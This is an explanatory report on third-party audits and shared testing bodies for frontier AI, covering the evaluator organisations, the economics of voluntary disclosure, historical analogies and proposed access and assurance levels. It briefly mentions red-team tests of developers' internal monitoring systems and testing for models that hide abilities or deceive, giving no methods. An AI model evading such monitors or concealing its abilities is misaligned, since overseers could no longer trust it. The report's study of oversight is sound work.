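# When Third-Party Audits and Shared Testing Bodies for Frontier AI Are Adopted

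## What are third-party audits and shared testing bodies for AI?

A third-party audit of an AI developer is a systematic check of the company's claims and practices by an outside body that sees non-public information. A shared testing body is an institution that tests or inspects several developers under common rules, whether an industry, a government or a non-profit runs it. Both exist in early forms for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, roughly those within a year of the state of the art. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI publish safety claims that buyers, insurers and the public can rarely check, because much of the evidence is in unreleased model versions, internal test results and what employees know. Some developers let outsiders look at part of that evidence before a model goes on sale, some do so on narrow terms, and some hardly do it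 at all.

### Evaluation, verification and audit

Suppose a developer claims that its new model cannot help a novice build a biological weapon. Outsiders can examine the claim in several ways, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives each a fairly exact name.

Evaluation is any activity that measures or characterises a model, or the organisation that operates it. An evaluator might put virology questions to the model and score the answers, or give one group of beginners the model and another group only a search engine, and compare how well the groups do on the same task. Neither test can rule out harm, because a model that fails to help in one experiment may still help a more patient user. The worst behaviour an evaluation finds is therefore only a lower bound on the harm the system could do.

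Verification means confirming whether a specific claim or commitment is true. A verifier would check whether the developer ran the experiment it describes, whether it used the version it later released, and whether it left out less flattering results. The claim must be precise enough to be shown false. For example, the claim that a model "cannot help a novice" is hard to verify until someone defines "help" and "novice". Brundage and colleagues report that outside work on frontier AI has so far consisted mostly of measurement, partly because developers have seldom made claims specific enough to verify.

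An audit may use both methods, and it judges the results against a standard. The auditor examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims to give others assurance about them. In the weapon example, the auditor would test the model and check that the filter for dangerous questions runs in the product customers use. The auditor would also check the security of the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could strip the safeguards off. Finally, the auditor would ask who had the authority to stop the release if the tests went badly. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole company because a model can do harm without reaching the public, for instance while the developer's own staff use it. They also propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit's findings deserve.

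They wrote that frontier AI auditing, by that definition, did not yet exist at the end of 2025, although they counted one review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at the lowest level. Much of what press releases call "independent testing" is evaluation by an outsider.

A shared testing body would run the same weapon test on every developer's model, with the same instructions for the beginners taking part and the same pass mark, so that outsiders could compare the results. Several organisations already test models from more than one company, but mostly under confidential contracts negotiated separately with each developer rather than under common rules.

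### The organisations

Non-profit evaluators do much of the specialised work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies how far AI systems can act on their own, Apollo Research focuses on deception, Transluce examines models' internal workings, and SecureBio tests what models know about biology. Commercial assessors include Gray Swan and Haize Labs, which try to break models' safeguards, and the consulting firm Accenture. In September 2026, Anthropic agreed to embed Accenture staff at Anthropic.

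The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the largest government institute, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year by Brundage and colleagues' count. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has far fewer resources. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside assessments as a complement to the work of internal teams, for use "where appropriate". Third-party evaluators founded their own group, the AI Evaluator Forum, in December 2025.

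*Frontier AI Auditing* has the most detailed survey available of current practice, but it was written by people who want more auditing and in some cases would carry it out. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes auditing, and his co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Where no published source existed, they relied on their own experience.

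The field is small. Brundage and colleagues estimate that it employs a few hundred people full time. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman put the number of organisations worldwide at a few dozen. Freedman heads Fathom, a non-profit that lobbies for independent verification.

### Five respects in which adoption varies

A developer that reports "external testing" may mean that outside testers had a weekend with the public chatbot or three weeks with an unreleased model. Any measure of adoption therefore has to include several factors, such as how long testers had and which model they could use.

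The most basic question is whether an outside check happens at all, and for which models. Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessments were one-off, and that companies frequently updated their systems without inviting the assessors back. An assessment made at launch may therefore no longer describe the product a month later.

Depth of access matters as much. With black-box access, the tester sends inputs and reads outputs, as any customer does. Gray-box access adds a partial view of how the system works, such as the chain of thought, which is the text a model writes before it answers. White-box access adds the weights and internal activations. Testers may also get training data, internal documents, interviews with staff, and "helpful-only" versions of the model, which have not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Access to a helpful-only version is decisive for testing the weapon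 claim, because the public version may show only that the model refuses, not what it can do when it doesn't refuse.

The depth of an audit also depends on how much time evaluators have. NPR reported that SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for SecureBio to test the GPT-6 Astra model before its release in September 2026, but SecureBio received four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often requires 20 business days or more.

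Philanthropy and the AI developers themselves fund most assessment today. The two sources are not always easy to separate. METR, for example, takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that it uses their products without paying for all the computing power.

Control over publication varies just as widely. Some evaluators post full reports on their own websites. Other evaluations get only a sentence in a system card, the document a developer issues with a new model, and that sentence may not name the evaluator. When the contract lets the developer decide what to publish, readers cannot tell whether the evaluator found no problems or the developer withheld the findings.

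Finally, a company that refuses to take part may or may not face a penalty, such as a fine, a lost contract or an exclusion from its insurance coverage. At the end of 2025, participation was voluntary. The closest thing to a penalty came from the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Companies that sign the code accept independent external evaluation when they can find qualified assessors, and in return the EU presumes that they comply with its AI Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed when Brundage and colleagues wrote.

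### Outside testing in 2023 and 2024

The first outside tests of frontier models were small and informal. In early 2023, a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The team became a separate organisation, METR, that December.

Many people took these tests for audits, but METR later rejected that description, calling them informal pilots or research collaborations that provided no meaningful oversight. The team worked under non-disclosure agreements and was neither allowed nor required to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that the findings would affect the release decision.

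ARC's access was also limited. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks) and had no access to the version that OpenAI released. That version was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts, improvements directly relevant to the limits ARC had observed. OpenAI concluded that a reliable judgment would need further experiments on the final model. The 2023 pilots did well in the first of the five respects above, but in few of the others.

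In 2024, Google gave outside groups black-box access to a February version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for several weeks, let them turn the safety filters down or off, and paid them for their time. That November, nine countries and the European Union set up a network of public institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) calls third-party evaluators "crucial to supporting trusted adoption of advanced AI".

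### How common outside evaluation is now

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic count, scoring 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. Five of the 13 (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) named the outside parties they contract to evaluate risk. Only four tested their flagship model for risks before release and published the results on release, and only IBM published enough for an outsider to repeat the evaluation. The table compares the index's results for the largest developers with what Brundage and colleagues observed at about the same time. The risk score is the share of five indicators that a company met, and two of the five concern outside evaluators.

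| Developer | Names contracted risk evaluators, per Wan and colleagues | Risk score, per Wan and colleagues | Dealings with outside assessors, per Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | 60% | Ongoing relationships with private evaluators and government institutes |
| Anthropic | Yes | 60% | Ongoing relationships with private evaluators and government institutes |
| Amazon | Yes | 40% | Some published detail on specific evaluations |
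| Google | No | 20% | Uses outside assessors, with less public detail |
| Meta | No | 20% | Variable |
| Mistral | No | 0% | Variable |
| xAI | No | 0% | Variable |
| DeepSeek | No | 20% | No known outside testing before release |
| Alibaba | No | 0% | No known outside testing before release |

These figures measure disclosure, not use. Google's system cards often mention third-party assessment without naming the assessor, so a "No" in its row means Google didn't disclose who did the testing. The index covers the flagship models of May 2025, which are now several generations old.

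Its best-known result is a fall in the average transparency score from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. The two scores are hard to compare because Wan and colleagues replaced or rewrote most of their indicators, keeping only nine unchanged, and the set of companies also changed. Part of the fall may come from a harder test. But fewer developers also cooperated, with the number submitting reports dropping from 14 in 2024 to seven in 2025.

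More recent evidence supports this, but less strongly. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute grades developers on safety, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of the variety of outside testers it works with. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades overall. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, seven experts gave the grades after reading public documents and the companies' own survey answers. A developer that tests well in private but discloses nothing would therefore score badly.

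The survey answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) show what OpenAI, a leading participant, offered external testers of GPT-5 Thinking. The testers listed include CAISI, UK AISI and the AI Red Team of Microsoft, which is an investor in OpenAI. The longest continuous access lasted between two and three weeks. The deepest access included a version of the model without refusal training or filters, which an evaluator would need to test the weapon claim.

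METR, an evaluator that could disclose nothing in 2023, now publishes under its own name. Between October 2025 and September 2026 it published reviews of several Anthropic risk reports, an account of three weeks spent attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems, and summaries of tests it ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before release. But every review of a particular company or model on METR's list of publications concerns Anthropic or OpenAI.

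OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are all American companies that compete for much the same customers, but they differ in how they treat outside evaluators. OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly give named outsiders access, Google gives outsiders access but usually doesn't name them, and Meta and xAI have been inconsistent. IBM and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to businesses, disclose more about risk evaluation than most of the better-known developers. By the end of 2025, even the most open developers had allowed outside examination of their models far more often than of the companies themselves.

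Several factors may explain when developers adopt third-party audits and shared testing bodies. Developers know more about their models than customers can observe, a gap called information asymmetry. A safe developer may therefore pay for an audit to prove its quality, and customers may then become suspicious of developers that don't. Audits also take money and time and can expose secrets, which may deter developers. Liability could push either way, since an audit may document reasonable care or give evidence to a plaintiff. One company's accident can damage the whole industry's reputation, which might lead rivals to build a testing body together. Governments can offer expertise that private evaluators lack, or they can compel developers to take part. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies hold all the bargaining power, which would mean that developers decide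 the terms of access. Wan and colleagues found wide differences between companies under similar pressures, and attributed much of the variation in disclosure to each organisation's priorities.

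## Why would a developer pay to have its own claims checked?

A developer that spends heavily on safety earns little from it if customers cannot tell its model from a careless rival's. Both companies can publish the same claims, and the careless one has lower costs. Economists have studied this situation in other markets since 1970. Their work explains why a careful developer might pay for an audit and why few developers may end up doing so.

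### The market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) attributes the large drop in a car's value when it leaves the showroom to a difference in what owners and buyers know. An owner soon learns whether the car is good or a "lemon", but a buyer cannot tell. Good and bad used cars therefore sell at the same price, which is too low for the owners of good cars. These owners tend to keep their cars, so the cars on offer are worse than the cars on the road.

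With many grades of quality, trade can stop altogether. In Akerlof's example, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Owners value a car at exactly its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to change hands. But if the price is 1, only owners whose cars have a quality below 1 will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5, which buyers value at 0.75, so they refuse to pay 1. If the price drops to 0.75, the better cars leave the market, the average quality falls to 0.375, and buyers value the average car at only about 0.56. No car sells at any price, because buyers value the average car on offer at no more than three-quarters of its price.

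Brundage and colleagues expect a similar problem in frontier AI, where a cautious developer pays for safety work and a less cautious one makes similar claims while spending less. The market for AI models has not collapsed as Akerlof's used-car market did. Customers can see how well a model writes code or summarises a contract, and they can buy on that basis. If there is a lemons problem, it concerns the qualities customers cannot see, and it would lead developers to spend too little on safety rather than customers to stop buying.

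Akerlof also listed institutions that reduce the problem. A guarantee moves the risk from the buyer to the seller, and a brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by no longer buying from the company. Brands probably already give AI developers some reason to maintain quality, since a developer whose model keeps inventing facts will lose customers. But customers can only punish faults they notice. Dranove and Jin (2010) observe in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of the economics, that even experienced buyers often cannot connect a failure to a defect, as when a patient does badly after surgery. The risk of a rare disaster is even harder to judge, since few customers will have experienced one before they choose a model.

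### How silence becomes bad news

A good seller does better if it can prove its quality. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed in 1981 that, under certain conditions, nearly every seller will then disclose its quality even if no law requires it. Economists call this unraveling.

Suppose an AI developer's safety quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the developer can prove it at no cost. If all developers stay silent, buyers assume the average, 50, and pay accordingly. A developer at 90 is then underpaid, so it discloses, as does every other developer above 50. Buyers now know that the silent developers are below 50, with an average of 25. Every developer above 25 then has a reason to disclose, which lowers the average of those still silent to 12.5. This continues until only the worst developer has nothing to gain from disclosing, and buyers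 treat silence as proof of the lowest quality.

The argument does not depend on competition. Dranove and Jin point out that a monopolist would disclose too, because what drives it is the suspicion of buyers. It does depend on a good deal else, and they count eight assumptions:

- quality runs along a single, well-defined dimension
- sellers know their own quality completely, and nobody else does
- disclosure costs nothing
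- sellers do not act strategically towards their rivals
- buyers will pay something for any improvement in quality
- buyers all have the same preferences
- buyers draw the right conclusion from silence
- buyers know how quality varies across the market

Several of these are doubtful for frontier AI. Safety has many dimensions, and a model that resists misuse by terrorists may still leak a customer's files. Developers do not fully know how safe their own models are. If buyers think a silent developer may not have run the tests, a developer with bad results can withhold them and look like one that ran no tests.

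A seller with a good result may still choose not to disclose it. Dranove and Jin cite an argument by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts that a manufacturer whose cigarettes did less harm than its rivals' would have been reluctant to say so, because doing so would have reminded smokers that all cigarettes do harm. A developer that advertised an audit showing its model gave less help with weapons than other models would run the same risk. Dranove and Jin also mention that a seller with a good score today may fear having to publish a worse one later. That fear should be strong in an industry where companies replace their models every few months.

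### When an audit costs money

Even if the other assumptions held, an audit would not be free. Robert Verrecchia, an accounting scholar, showed in 1983 that unraveling stops partway when disclosure has a cost, which may be a fee or the advantage that competitors gain from the information. Sellers above some quality threshold disclose and those below it do not. Buyers can then no longer treat silence as proof of the lowest quality, because some fairly good sellers stay silent to avoid the cost. Dranove and Jin credit similar results to Grossman and Oliver Hart in 1980 and to Boyan Jovanovic in 1982.

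The numbers in the following example are invented, not estimates for any real company. Safety quality, q, is again equally likely to take any value from 0 to 100. An audit costs c and reveals q exactly. Buyers pay for only a fraction, a, of quality, so a developer that proves its quality can charge a × q.

Let t be the quality at which a developer does equally well with or without an audit. With the audit it earns a × t, less the cost c. Without the audit it earns what buyers will pay for the average silent developer. The silent developers lie between 0 and t, so their average quality is t/2, and buyers pay a × t/2. Setting the two amounts equal gives

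t = 2c/a

Developers above t pay for an audit and developers below it stay silent.

Suppose an audit costs c = 10 and a = 1, so that buyers pay for all the quality they can confirm. At first every developer is silent and the price is 50, so only developers with quality above 60 buy an audit. The average quality of the rest is then 30, which makes an audit worthwhile for developers above 40. The threshold falls to 30, 25 and 22.5 in the next rounds and settles at 20, so four in five developers end up with an audit.

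The result changes a great deal when buyers care about only part of safety quality:

| Fraction of safety quality buyers pay for (a) | Threshold for buying an audit (t), with c = 10 | Developers that buy an audit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 80 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 200, above the top of the scale | None |

In the last row, even a perfect developer has no reason to pay for an audit. It could charge 10 after an audit that costs 10, which leaves it with nothing. Without an audit, it can charge 5, the price of average quality. Demand for audits disappears once a falls to 0.2. Only the ratio of c to a matters, so halving the cost of an audit has the same effect on demand as doubling what buyers will pay for safety.

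The fraction a will be small when the harm falls on people who are not customers. A bank that uses an AI model to answer letters will pay to keep its clients' records from leaking, because it would face the consequences. It has much less reason to pay for a lower chance that a stranger will use the same model to make a pathogen, because it would bear only a tiny share of the damage and its choice of supplier hardly changes the risk. Private demand for audits is therefore likely to be weakest for the hazards that would hurt the most outsiders.

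This also limits a result that opponents of compulsory audits could cite. Jovanovic found that when cost is the only reason sellers stay silent, forcing them to disclose wastes resources. His conclusion is reasonable if buyers bear all the harm from a bad product, since they can then weigh the cost of an audit against its full value. It does not apply when harm falls on third parties, because buyers don't take that harm into account.

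### How much a certifier reveals

The auditor in the example reports exactly what it finds. But in 1999 the economist Alessandro Lizzeri found that a certifier with no competitors, free to choose both its fee and how much to publish, may earn the most by publishing almost nothing.

The same invented scale shows why. Suppose that testing costs the certifier nothing and that buyers pay in full for quality, so a = 1. If the certifier publishes exact scores, its fee replaces c. At a fee of 25, the threshold is 50, so half the developers pay and the certifier earns an average of 12.5 for each developer in the market, which is the most it can earn with any fee.

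Now suppose the certifier publishes only a list of the developers that took its test. If every developer is on the list, buyers value each of them at the average, 50. They assume that any developer missing from the list is the worst and pay it nothing, so every developer will pay a fee of just under 50 to be included. The certifier earns nearly four times as much, and buyers learn nothing about which developers are safer. If some products would leave buyers worse off, Lizzeri's certifier publishes only which products would not.

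Competition between certifiers does not reliably solve this. In the models that Dranove and Jin review, it can make ratings more informative, but it can also let sellers shop for the most flattering one. They cite Benjamin Edelman's study of TRUSTe, a company that issued seals of trustworthiness to websites. Edelman found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it, and he blamed the company for issuing seals without much checking.

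Lizzeri's argument explains little about AI testing so far. METR takes no payment from developers, and government institutes are not funded by fees, so neither has the motive to publish less that Lizzeri's fee-charging certifier has. The argument would matter more if commercial firms began to sell a simple "audited" badge. The assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose would make such a badge less useful to a weak developer, because readers could see how much checking had been done.

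### Voluntary audits in finance

Financial auditing is the best historical case of companies paying for checks that no law required. Michael Jensen and William Meckling explained the motive in 1976. When an owner sells some of a company's shares but continues to manage it, investors expect the owner to spend some of their money on personal comforts, so they offer less for the shares. The owner bears this loss, and can gain by paying for an audit if it reassures investors enough to raise the sale price by more than the auditor's fee.

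Ross Watts and Jerold Zimmerman looked for evidence of this motive in business history, and in a 1983 paper they traced audits back to the English merchant guilds and early joint-stock companies, long before legislatures required them. In 1982, Chee Chow studied American companies traded on the New York Stock Exchange and over the counter in 1926, seven years before the first federal securities law. He found that companies with more debt, and with more loan conditions based on accounting figures, were more likely to hire an outside auditor. He found weaker evidence that larger companies were also more likely to hire one.

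Lenders and shareholders are a nearly ideal audience for an audit. They risk their own money, so a in the example is close to 1, and they can withhold that money or charge more for it. Accounts also cover things that both sides can measure in dollars. Even so, legislatures later made audits compulsory for listed companies.

### Incomplete disclosure by health plans

American health insurance in the 1990s is a closer comparison, because patients, like users of AI, could not easily judge what they were buying. Jin's *Competition and disclosure incentives* examines health maintenance organisations (HMOs), insurers that limit their members to certain doctors. From 1991 an independent non-profit, the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), offered to inspect HMOs. A team that included physicians reviewed each applicant, and the NCQA published the outcome even when it refused accreditation.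 Applicants paid a $10,000 fee and spent another $20,000 to $90,000 preparing for the review.

By the end of 1998, only 36% of HMOs had applied for accreditation, although they covered 69% of HMO patients. Some large employers, including Xerox, had required or requested accreditation from the plans they dealt with, but this demand was not enough to produce the complete disclosure that the theory predicts.

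More surprisingly, Jin found that in counties with more competing HMOs, at least one was more likely to apply for accreditation, and the first application came earlier. But a smaller share of the HMOs in those counties applied, and it was rarer for all of them to do so. Jin concluded that HMOs used accreditation to stand out. Once one plan has done so, a rival may do better by competing on something else. She cautions that the correlation is not necessarily causal.

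Competition between AI developers might have similar effects. Jin's account would predict a split like the one between OpenAI and Anthropic on one side and Meta and xAI on the other. But five or six companies are too few to test the account, and these companies differ in many other ways.

HMOs could also publish standard scores on matters such as vaccination and cancer screening. McCormick, Himmelstein and colleagues (2002), in *Relationships Between Low Quality-of-Care Scores and HMO's Subsequent Public Disclosure*, followed the 329 HMOs that did so in 1997. A year later, 161 had stopped. The odds of stopping were 3.6 times as high for HMOs in the bottom third for quality as for those in the top third. Cost cannot explain most of the withdrawals, because just over half of the HMOs that stopped publishing still collected the scores and sent them to the NCQA. McCormick and colleagues thought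 it most likely that these HMOs feared another low score and expected little stigma from not publishing. Until shortly before the study appeared, the NCQA let HMOs remain eligible for accreditation even if they refused to publish.

Jung (2010), in *Incentives for Voluntary Disclosure of Quality Information in HMO Markets*, also found that unraveling occurred but was incomplete. Jung suggests another motive for silence: good published scores might attract sicker and more expensive members to an HMO. An AI developer may have similar reasons to withhold a good result, for instance if publishing it would show rivals how to match it.

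Producers of salad dressing could state the fat content on the label cheaply and credibly, but many of those with fattier products did not. When the law required them to, sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly, according to a study by Alan Mathios that Dranove and Jin describe. Shoppers had evidently not assumed the worst about dressings that didn't list their fat content.

Restaurants in Los Angeles County came closer to what the theory predicts. Inspectors gave each one a hygiene grade card, which some municipalities required restaurants to post and others let owners choose whether to post. Jin and Phillip Leslie found that hygiene improved substantially under both rules, with little practical difference between them. The inspection had already taken place, so posting the card was free, and customers could guess that a restaurant without a posted card had a poor grade. But when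 a frontier developer publishes nothing, outsiders may not know whether anyone tested its model.

### SOC 2 reports

Voluntary audits spread recently among software companies because customers demanded them. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on how a service company protects the data and systems its customers rely on, based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The auditor examines, for example, who can log in to sensitive systems and how the company responds to a breach. A Type 1 report covers the design of the company's controls on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months.

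Companies buy SOC 2 reports because large customers ask for them before signing a contract, and because a single report can replace a separate security questionnaire from each customer. No general American law requires the reports. OpenAI and Anthropic both make theirs available to business customers, so frontier developers will evidently pay for an outside audit when it helps them sell.

The conditions are favourable in almost every respect. The data at risk belong to the customer, who can refuse to buy, the standard already exists, and many accounting firms can do the work. But the reports don't assess whether a model would act against its developer's instructions or help someone build a weapon. They are relevant to one catastrophic hazard, the theft of a model's weights, because some of the same controls protect both customer data and weights. Still, a general opinion on a company's controls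 falls well short of showing that the company could stop a determined foreign intelligence service.

An audit that covers only what customers care about may draw effort away from everything else. Dranove and Jin report such a case among American nursing homes. Susan Lu found that after a federal programme began publishing some of the quality measures it collected, the homes did not improve significantly on those measures and got worse on the unpublished ones.

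### What customers, investors and employees have asked for

The case for private demand for audits in frontier AI rests mostly on predictions. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, published in *Fortune*, reports an interview with Miles Brundage, the head of AVERI, an organisation that exists to promote audits. Brundage said that large companies that buy AI models may demand audits to be sure that the models work as promised and carry no hidden risks. Investors may demand them before committing billions of dollars, and insurers may make them a condition of cover. Kahn names no customer or investor that had yet refused a deal for lack of an audit.

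Customers' known concerns are mostly about failures that would directly harm their own operations. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage says corporate buyers worry, for example, that a model will delete their files or invent legal cases. An audit of reliability and data security would address these concerns, even if it left out biological weapons.

The transparency index by Wan and colleagues is consistent with this explanation but cannot confirm it. IBM and AI21 Labs may have disclosed so much about risk evaluation because business customers demanded it, or they may simply have had less to lose by disclosing it. If customers took silence as bad news, developers would have had a strong reason to keep submitting reports to the index, yet fewer did so in 2025.

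Brundage and colleagues argue that audits would help buyers by giving them a shared assessment, so that a hospital or government agency without AI experts would not have to examine a model itself. But sharing the assessment also weakens each buyer's reason to press for an audit, because it would benefit just as much if another customer did so. Brundage and colleagues also warn that if only some developers take part, the responsible ones will bear costs that the others avoid.

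Investors have more influence than most customers, and a stock-market listing is a natural time for them to use it. When Kahn wrote in January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing to go public within a year or two. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) opens with a similar situation, in which the reader is considering a new share offering. The company's officers present an audited financial statement, an earnings forecast reviewed by their bankers and an impressive demonstration of new technology. A frontier developer could offer investors all three without letting an outsider examine the safety of its models, because the compulsory audit covers only the accounts.

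Brundage told Kahn that a listed developer without safety audits could face shareholder lawsuits or action by the US Securities and Exchange Commission if something went wrong and contributed to a large fall in its share price. That gives investors a reason to care about catastrophic risk, but only as far as the share price reflects it. Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, while the damage from a pandemic or an attack on a power grid could be many times what the company is worth. In the example above, investors would have a higher value of a than most customers for this kind of harm, but probably still well below 1.

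Of the three groups, employees have spoken most directly about catastrophe. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They described risks as severe as human extinction and wrote that AI companies had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. They asked the companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. That would give outsiders information an auditor would want, but they did not ask for regular audits.

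Some employees have since supported audits with their own money. AVERI told Kahn that its donors include current and former staff of frontier developers below executive level, who Brundage said "know where the bodies are buried". Employees have better information than customers or investors, and developers compete hard to hire them, so a threat to leave may influence developers somewhat. But many employees own shares in their employer and would lose money if an audit delayed a release. Neither Kahn nor Brundage reports how many employees gave or how much.

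AVERI is working on purchasing rules for companies and on what investors should check before investing. It does not rely on private demand alone, and also wants governments to require audits when they buy AI for uses such as health and defence, where the buyer is answerable to other people.

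## What does it cost to verify a claim about a frontier model?

In the earlier example, the number of developers that bought an audit depended on its cost, c. For a frontier model, that cost has four parts. An audit takes staff time and computing power. It may delay a release. It exposes trade secrets, and sometimes details that would help someone cause harm. It may also reach the wrong conclusion. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) distinguishes false negatives, which miss a dangerous ability and may lead to public harm, from false positives, which overstate a danger and may keep a useful product off the market.

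### Fees, staff time and delay

Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit lasting several weeks to a few months would cost about $300,000 to $600,000. A deeper audit would cost $1 million or more, and continuous oversight would cost several million dollars a year. They stress that these figures are very uncertain, but even the highest is small for a company that raises billions.

Staff time may be harder to find than money. The developer has to set up secure access, collect documents and answer questions. Charnock and colleagues point out that the employees who know how to do this may be too busy. The outside team can be very small. METR says that in the autumn of 2026, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring.

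Delay probably matters more to a developer than the fee. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

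If a developer sells a model for six months before replacing it, a wait of twenty business days, or four weeks, takes up about 15% of the model's time on the market. The developer can shorten the wait by giving evaluators an early version while it keeps working on the model, but the model may then change so much before release that the results no longer apply.

### What each kind of access can establish

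No evaluation can rule out harm, but an auditor who can only send queries is likely to miss more problems than one with deeper access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt et al., 2024) gives several reasons. Nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. The auditor also cannot study the model separately from the filters around it. And a developer that knows the test questions can change the model's answers to them without correcting the underlying fault.

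Deeper access answers some of the questions that queries leave open, but it also increases the damage a leak could do.

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What a leak could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | How the product responds to the inputs tried | Little, unless the model is still secret |
| A model without safeguards | What the model can do if its safeguards fail | Dangerous answers, and a tool for producing more |
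| Fine-tuning and the probabilities behind each output | Abilities that ordinary prompts do not bring out, and more precise scores from fewer tests | Clues to the model's size and design |
| Weights and internal activity | Weaknesses that only a direct search of the model would find, and possible signs that it is hiding an ability | The model itself |
| Training records and internal test reports | Whether the training data covered dangerous topics or the test questions, and whether the developer reported its own tests fairly | Methods that rivals could copy |
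| Staff interviews | Whether employees follow the written policies | Plans and internal disagreements |

Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" for access to training records and other background material. Even an auditor with the model's weights would need this material to trace a fault to the data that caused it.

Some dispute that auditors need deeper access. When Google lobbied the European Union on its AI Act in 2021, it claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues more carefully that queries provide evidence about the actual system, work whatever its internal design, and carry less risk than deeper access. The paper therefore treats queries as the minimum for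 an informative audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view, since queries can be necessary without being sufficient.

The evidence for deeper access comes mostly from models whose weights anyone can download. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model, so the value of these methods for the largest commercial systems is a reasonable expectation rather than an established result. Stephen Casper also co-wrote the papers led by Charnock and Brundage, so the agreement among the three is not independent confirmation.

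Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three access levels:

- AL1 consists of queries, including queries to versions without safeguards, and basic information such as a list of the protections in place. Evaluators get at least 20 business days. It might suit a minor update.
- AL2 adds fine-tuning, output probabilities and a description of how the developer ran its own tests, again with at least 20 business days. It might suit a model with significantly greater abilities.
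- AL3 adds the model's internal activity, a detailed breakdown of its training data and the developer's full test reports, with more than 20 business days. It might suit a model whose release depends on the results.

By this standard, the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not have enough time even for AL1. Charnock and colleagues nevertheless consider AL2 "clearly within reach". They also suggest that the benefits of deeper access may outweigh its costs, because companies already accept outside assessments that no law requires. That inference is weak, since a company may let accountants inspect its data security and still have good reason to refuse an outsider access to its weights.

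### The four AI Assurance Levels

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) describes how far readers can rely on the auditor's conclusion, whereas an access level describes what a developer hands over. Brundage and colleagues define four AALs, each of which includes the access of the levels below it.

| Level | Length | Main access | Auditor | Rough cost | When feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
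| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with filters on or off; chain of thought; a few internal documents and interviews | One organisation or a small team | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access; samples of logs and training data; records of computing use, decisions and incidents; interviews in several departments | One or more accredited organisations | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with better protection of secrets and standard methods |
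| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; full training data; internal messages about safety; authority to examine anything | Several accredited auditors, under an oversight body | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with significant investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Records that reveal tampering; inspections of buildings and hardware at short notice | Several independent teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with significant investment |

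Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. With the methods available when they wrote, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. The dates are guesses, and the people who made them want the investment to happen.

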